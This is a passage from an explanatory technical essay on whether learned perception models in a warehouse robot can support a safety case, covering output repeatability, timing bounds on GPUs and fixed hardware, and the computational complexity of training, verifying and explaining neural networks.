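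The typing speed in that accident, like the batch size on a language-model server, was an input that affected the result and that nobody had recorded. Rounding affects conventional code too. *Uncertain but Useful* (2025) compared FastSurfer, a learned program that maps regions of the brain in scans, with its conventional predecessor FreeSurfer. FreeSurfer's results varied, but small numerical disturbances during training made FastSurfer's vary at least as much.

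If EUROCAE's contrast with other avionics software is about repeatability, it is therefore too strong. A frozen network with fixed arithmetic runs the same sequence of multiplications and additions for every image and has fewer opportunities for timing errors than a program with several threads.

### Repeating a test, replaying an accident and claiming a failure rate

Varying results and unseeded sampling both make a test harder to repeat. If a component fails on a certain input in 1 run out of 10, a single test has a 90% chance of missing the fault, and engineers need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. With a repeatable component, one run is enough to show whether it fails on that input. Randomness in training matters here only if the team wants to recreate the model from its data, which is unnecessary if it keeps the file of weights.

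To replay an accident, investigators also need the exact inputs. A camera that takes ten 640 × 480 grey images a second produces about 3 MB a second, so the robot can store its last minute in 184 MB. The team should avoid the usual video compression, which alters pixels and could change the algorithm's output. The recording should also include the software version and, if the robot relies on a server, the batch sizes. After the Tempe crash, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a newer version of its software. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that the new version would have classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the impact and started to brake in time.

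A claim about a failure rate does not require determinism. A deterministic program can have a failure rate because its inputs vary, and a component whose results vary on the same input has one too. For such a component, *F*(*x*) in the formula for the failure probability is the fraction of runs that fail on input *x*, such as 0.1, instead of 0 or 1. The claim does require a representative test on the same type of installation that the robots will use. Calibrated scores would help to estimate the rate in conditions where nobody has labelled the images, but only if the calibration held there.

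Unpredictability affects a different step, the inference from inputs that engineers have tested to those they have not. The detector can give different answers to images that look alike, so even if it gives the same answer every time engineers repeat a test, that is little evidence of how it will handle the next image.

The team can easily settle the dispute over repeatability for any given robot. It could run 10,000 recorded encounters through the detector 100 times on each of several copies of the robot's computer, including after restarts and while other programs are running. At 0.1 seconds per encounter, this takes about 28 hours per computer. If every score is identical to the last bit, the team has no good reason to call that detector non-deterministic in a safety case. If some scores differ, the team will know by how much, and can widen the safety margins or make the arithmetic run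 in a fixed order.

Engineers could also measure predictability, although they rarely do. The team could collect 200 new encounters, half of which the detector missed, and ask engineers who know the detector well to predict which ones it missed. For the laser rule, engineers given the measured distances would get nearly all such predictions right. If they did little better for the detector than the 50% expected from guessing, the result would support the IET's claim that learning sacrifices predictability. If they got 90% right, they would understand the detector's weaknesses well enough to write many of them into the operating domain, and they could use the 10% they got wrong to decide what to test next.

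## What is known about the computational complexity of learned algorithms?

A detector that always gives the same answer can still give it too late. At 1.5 m/s, each extra 0.1 s of delay adds 0.15 m to the robot's stopping distance, so the safety case needs an upper limit on the detector's running time. Engineers who say that learned algorithms have unknown complexity may mean that no such limit exists, or that nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a model, prove something about it, or explain its answers. A safety argument does not depend equally on these four kinds of complexity.

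### The cost of running a frozen network

Suppose that one layer of the robot's network receives 64 numbers at each of 56 × 56 positions in the image. From the 3 × 3 neighbourhood of each position, it calculates 128 new numbers. The layer has 3 × 3 × 64 × 128 = 73,728 weights and uses every one of them at every position:

$$73{,}728 \times 56 \times 56 \approx 231 \text{ million multiplications}$$

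The number is the same for an empty aisle and a crowded one. Memory use is just as predictable. At 4 bytes per number, the weights take up 0.3 MB and the layer's output 1.6 MB. The complexity of a *feed-forward* network, in which the data passes through each layer once, is therefore known exactly, unlike that of many conventional programs.

The steps around the network can be less regular. A detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes for each object, so a conventional routine called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score, deletes the boxes that overlap it too much, and repeats with the rest. According to *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference* (2023), the number of comparisons grows with the number of boxes multiplied by the number of objects found, so 1,000 boxes and 10 objects need roughly 10,000 comparisons. In the worst case, no boxes overlap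 and each counts as an object, which gives the quadratic growth described in *SlowPerception* (2024).

The team can limit this by keeping only the 300 highest-scoring boxes, which need at most 44,850 comparisons. But if a person is in the 301st box, the robot will miss them, so the detector's requirements and tests have to include the limit.

A detector's design also affects how much its running time varies. *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving* (2022) found less variation in detectors that locate objects in one pass than in those that first propose regions and then examine them, because the number of proposed regions depends on the image.

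Some networks save time with *early exit*, stopping after an early layer if the answer already seems clear. *Mobile Embodied Agent Network (MEAN)* (2026) describes systems that accept a less confident answer when the computer is busy. The warehouse robot's decisions would then depend on how busy its computer is, and tests on an idle computer would not cover the decisions it makes when the computer is busy.

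The running time of language models is the hardest to bound, because they run the network again for every token they write, and the length of an answer is unknown until the model finishes it (*Adaptively Robust LLM Inference Optimization under Prediction Uncertainty*, 2025). In *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (2026), 27 calls to a language model averaged 3.0 s each, with a 95th percentile of 4.3 s, in which time the paper's robot travels about 6.5 m. The paper therefore keeps the model out of time-critical decisions and has it adjust the scheduling policy occasionally.

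*Agentic Driving Coach* (2026) sets a deadline for each answer instead. The researchers ran three Llama models 300 times each and used each model's longest time as its deadline, which was 186 ms for the smallest model and 613 ms for the largest. By the rule of three, 300 runs support only the claim that fewer than 1 in 100 later runs will take longer, so the system also needs a plan for late answers.

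### From a count of operations to a time limit

A network's running time depends on the hardware as well as the number of multiplications. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) reports a test of network code with no branches and no variable-length loops. In ten runs on an NVIDIA graphics processor, the time for the first convolution varied by about 1%, but the time for the whole network ranged from 16 to 54 ms. The paper concludes that nobody can guarantee a worst-case execution time on these processors, because their internal workings are not public.

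Manufacturers design GPUs to be fast on average, which makes their worst-case timing hard to analyse, according to *Real-Time Neural Network Inference on a Custom RISC-V Multicore Vector Processor* (2024). *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* (2026) adds that a GPU's own scheduler can reorder tasks that a program submits together, and develops a worst-case analysis for such tasks. Other programs can also interfere with timing. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) treats stable output and reliable timing as separate properties, and proposes that medical device makers measure both before selling a device.

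Much of the variation in delay comes from the ordinary processor that sends instructions to the GPU. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) made the GPU detect and process each new camera image without waiting for those instructions. This cut the variation in the delay between camera and display from 4.83 ms to 0.66 ms. The robot travels only 7 mm in 4.83 ms, so even the larger variation hardly matters at its speed. But these are measurements, and a longer test could still find a longer delay.

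Engineers can calculate a guaranteed upper limit on running time when the hardware is simpler. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) reports a limit of 82.83 ms for a model racing car's controller, and the controller's deadline is 100 ms. The guarantee requires fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with a set number of digits after the point, because the researchers could not accurately predict how long floating-point operations would take.

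ACETONE, a tool from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and its partners, turns a frozen feed-forward network into C code. Another tool can then estimate the code's worst-case execution time. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) describes how to spread the network's layers over several processor cores according to a fixed timetable. Cores that share memory can delay each other, and the researchers add a margin for these delays instead of analysing them in detail, so the resulting limit on execution time is reliable only if the margin is large enough.

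They chose ordinary cores partly because they think aviation is not yet ready for dedicated accelerators. Ordinary cores are slower, however. A core that does a billion multiplications a second needs 0.23 s for the single layer above, and the robot travels 0.35 m in that time. Special processors may make up the difference in speed. *MultiVic* (2025) describes a design in which a fixed timetable controls many small cores, and the main memory is the only part whose timing varies.

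For the robot, a conventional timer is probably the simplest solution. The team gives the detector 60 ms of each 0.1 s cycle. If no answer arrives in time, the timer, which runs on separate hardware, applies the brakes as if the image showed a person. A late answer then causes an unnecessary stop instead of a collision. If 1 answer in 10,000 is late, the robot stops about every 17 minutes, which is annoying but safe. This doesn't work for an aircraft, which can't stop in flight.

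### Why hard training matters little

Theorists call a method efficient if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*². For an *NP-complete* problem, an efficient method can check a proposed solution, but nobody knows an efficient method that always finds one, and most theorists believe none exists. An efficient method for one NP-complete problem could be adapted to solve all the others efficiently.

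Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in the late 1980s that training is NP-complete even for a network of three units, where the task is to decide whether any choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. In *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021), Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow proved that when a network only has to keep the total error below a limit, training is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Theorists expect this to be harder than any NP-complete problem, because solutions may not have a short written form that can be checked. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022) extended the result to fully connected two-layer networks with only two inputs and two outputs.

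If the theorists' beliefs are right, these results rule out an efficient method that succeeds on every possible data set. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) describes the hard task as training "to optimality", but the robot's team only needs weights that pass the tests, and it can discard a network that fails. Once the team has frozen the model, the robot never repeats the search for weights.

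Conventional engineering also relies on doing the hard search before the system runs. Finding the fastest timetable for ACETONE's cores is NP-complete, but the tool does this before the aircraft flies, and an assessor only has to check the resulting timetable. The difficulty of training would matter if the robot kept learning in service, because the search would then add to the running time. Because training is hard, the team also can't promise how long it will take to fix a weakness by retraining.

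### Why verification is NP-complete

A verifier has to decide whether any input in a stated range leads to a forbidden output. A *ReLU unit* calculates max(0, *s*) and is active if *s* is positive and inactive otherwise. Specifying which units are active leaves only linear equations and inequalities, which computers can solve efficiently.

Each unit can double the number of combinations to check. Twenty units have up to about a million combinations, and 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. A computer that checked a billion combinations a second would take a millisecond for 20 units and more than 10⁷³ years for 300.

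A cleverer method might avoid checking them all, but probably not for every network. Guy Katz and his colleagues argued in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2021) found mistakes in the proof and repaired them in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Suppose that each of several switches can be on (1) or off (0), and that the puzzle has a list of conditions such as "*a* or *b* or *c* is on". A network can test this condition with one ReLU unit:

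$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - a - b - c)$$

The result is 1 if at least one switch is on and 0 if all three are off. To require that *a* is off, the network uses 1 − *a* in place of *a*. The output is the sum of the results for all the conditions. With 50 conditions, it reaches 50 only when the switches satisfy all of them. A verifier that could always decide efficiently whether any setting of the switches does this could efficiently solve every puzzle of this kind, and such puzzles are NP-complete.

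A network also accepts inputs such as 0.5, which is neither on nor off, so it needs an extra test for each switch. The test in the original proof let through every value between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange used this one:

$$z = \max(0,\; \tfrac{1}{2} - x) + \max(0,\; x - \tfrac{1}{2}) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

At *x* = 0.5, *z* is −0.5, and it equals 0 only if *x* is 0 or 1. Katz and his colleagues fixed this part too in a later version. Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem is just as hard for networks with a single layer and a single output, so even shallow networks can be hard to verify.

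They showed that limiting the number of ReLU units does help, because an efficient method exists for any fixed limit. The small stopping-distance network described earlier has one ReLU unit and therefore only two cases.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and practical problems are often easier. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 units each, yet the best tools that Ladner and colleagues tested proved or disproved every property. Within a narrow range of inputs, most units are always active or always inactive, which leaves few combinations of active and inactive units to check.

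A verifier can also stay efficient if it may answer "unknown". *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) contrasts such incomplete verifiers with complete ones, which always reach an answer eventually but can take exponential time. An "unknown" is inconvenient for the robot's team but not dangerous, because the team can simplify the network or drop the claim. The difficulty of verification therefore limits which networks the team can use but does not make the proofs it obtains less trustworthy.

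### Rice's theorem and restricted code

Conventional programs are, in general, harder to verify than ReLU networks. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will finish. Henry Gordon Rice extended this in 1953 to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or none do. Such problems are *undecidable*, meaning that no method can solve every case, however long it runs.

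Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program will ever release a robot's brakes. Someone could write a program that runs another program, *P*, without giving it access to the brakes, and releases the brakes if and only if *P* finishes. The tool could then tell whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

Engineers can analyse safety-related code because they write it using only part of what a programming language allows. Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory listed ten rules for such code in *The Power of 10* (2006). The rules forbid recursion, in which a function calls itself, and requests for more memory after the program has started up. They also require every loop to have a fixed upper limit on its repetitions that a tool can check. MISRA C, a set of coding rules that began in the car industry, and SPARK, a restricted form of the language Ada,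 impose similar limits. A program that follows such rules always finishes, and engineers can bound its running time and memory use.

The rules make questions about the program decidable, but not necessarily easy to answer. A program with 300 "if" statements can also have 2³⁰⁰ paths. But a programmer usually wrote each "if" for a stated purpose, so engineers can check one function at a time and rely on the result when they check the next. Nobody wrote down a separate purpose for each unit in a network, and each unit typically feeds every unit in the next layer, so a verifier usually has to analyze the units together.

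A ReLU network with frozen weights resembles restricted code in two ways: it always finishes, and a computer can in principle answer any question about linear limits on its inputs and outputs. But it lacks a structure that divides the proof into small parts.

### Transformers and inputs of any length

*Transformers*, the networks behind most language models, accept inputs of different lengths, which makes them harder to verify. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) asked whether some input leads a transformer to a given output. The question is undecidable for idealised transformers with no limit on input length or arithmetic precision, as it is for unrestricted programs.

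Limiting the input's length makes the question decidable, and NP-complete when complexity is measured against that limit. Limiting only the numerical precision, as every real computer does, also makes it decidable, but it can still be harder than any problem in NP.

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) explains part of the difficulty. A transformer whose size grows only moderately with *N* can count up to 2 to the power of 2ᴺ, which is already about 2 × 10¹⁹ for *N* = 6. The shortest input that triggers a certain output can therefore be so long that tests with ordinary texts would never find it. Checking whether two transformers always give the same answer is equally hard, which makes it difficult for a team to prove that an update changed nothing.

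These proofs concern simplified transformers and inputs that no real system would accept. If the robot's language model accepts orders of at most 50 tokens, it will never process longer ones. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are still about 10²³⁵ possible orders, so the limit makes a proof possible in principle but not practical.

*A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) makes a more sweeping claim. It proves that some classification and training problems have no algorithm that is always correct, and suggests that digital hardware may be unable to meet legal requirements such as transparency. However, the proofs assume exact real numbers. The paper shows that the obstacle disappears once the numbers have a fixed number of digits, although no algorithm can decide in general which rounded values represent the original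 problem faithfully. A camera supplies brightness in whole steps and the robot stores its weights with limited precision, so the impossibility result does not apply to the frozen detector as a program. Testing is still needed to find out whether those steps describe the warehouse well enough.

### Which models allow efficient explanations

Theorists have also compared models by how much computation it takes to explain their decisions. One kind of explanation is a *sufficient reason*, a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. Suppose a robot's detector adds up points for the features it finds: 4 for a human outline, 2 for a high-visibility jacket, 1 for movement and 1 for an upright posture. The robot stops at 5 points or more. For a worker with all four features, no single feature is a sufficient reason, but the outline and the jacket together are, because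 they give 6 points by themselves.

In this linear model, a computer can find the smallest sufficient reason by sorting the features by weight and adding them one at a time until the rest cannot change the decision. This works because a jacket is worth 2 points whatever the other features are. In a network, the effect of the jacket can depend on every other feature, so a computer may have to try many combinations.

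Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared three types of model whose features are all yes or no:

| Question about one decision | Linear model | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few features have to change to reverse it? | Efficient | Efficient | NP-complete |
| Do these features guarantee it? | Efficient | Efficient | As hard as proving a property of the network |
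| What is the smallest set of features that guarantees it? | Efficient | NP-complete | Probably harder than NP-complete |
| How many inputs with these features get the answer "person"? | Hard counting problem | Efficient | Hard counting problem |

The results support the common belief that linear models and trees are easier to explain than networks, though neither is easier for every question. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computing time is the right measure of interpretability. A computer might quickly answer most of these questions about a tree with a million branches, even if no person could understand the tree.

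The ranking of models by difficulty can change when the question is about all of a model's decisions instead of one. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) examines how hard it is to find the smallest set of features that determines every decision. For decision trees, this can be done efficiently, although the same task for a single decision is NP-complete. For linear models, the task is efficient for a single decision but hard for all of them. For neural networks, it is easier for all decisions than for one, but still hard.

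*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) gives a more encouraging result for networks. It replaces the guarantee with a probability and considers only a fixed set of recorded inputs. An efficient method can then find a set of features that determines the answers with, say, 95% probability on average and from which no feature can be dropped. The robot's team could use this method to check whether its detector relies on jackets in 10,000 recordings, if the team can first describe each recording by a list of features that the detector receives. But the result does not apply to a worker unlike any in the recordings.

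### Rules for models like the rules for code

Unknown complexity harms a safety argument when the argument needs a time limit or a proof and nobody can obtain it before the system enters service. A team can often prevent this by restricting the model in advance, as coding rules restrict a program:

| Rule for safety-related code | Comparable rule for a model | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Every loop has a fixed upper limit, and there is no recursion | No early exit, and fixed limits on image size, number of boxes and length of answers | Engineers can bound the number of operations |
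| The program requests no memory after start-up | All layers have a fixed size | Engineers can bound the memory |
| Tasks follow a timetable on hardware with predictable timing | The same, with fixed-point arithmetic | Engineers can turn the number of operations into a time limit |
| Functions are short and have a stated purpose | Several small networks, each with a few meaningful inputs and its own requirement | A verifier can deal with one network at a time |
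| The programmer avoids constructs that tools cannot analyse | A limit on the number of ReLU units, or only non-negative weights | A verifier has fewer cases, or can prove a property from the signs of the weights |

The first three rules would reduce the accuracy of the robot's detector only slightly, apart from the effect of coarser arithmetic. Slower hardware, though, might force the team to choose a smaller network. The last two rules are much more restrictive. A programmer can usually replace recursion with an equivalent loop, but nobody knows how to recognise people with a handful of inputs and 20 ReLU units. These two rules suit the stopping-distance network, which has few inputs and a simple task.

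Better verification methods would make it possible to verify larger networks, but would not necessarily explain why those networks work. *Complexity and Explainable AI* (2023), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, considers what would happen if NP-complete problems had efficient solutions. Computers could then find the smallest possible circuit for a task, but people might have no idea why it worked. The computer scientist Ryan Williams replied that computers could also find the shortest proof of any true claim about the circuit, and other software could check that proof. Engineers could then rely on the circuit without understanding it.

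That would be enough for the stopping-distance network, because its team can write down the claim that the predicted distance is never too short. The camera detector would still need a definition of a person in terms of pixels, which faster computing does not provide.
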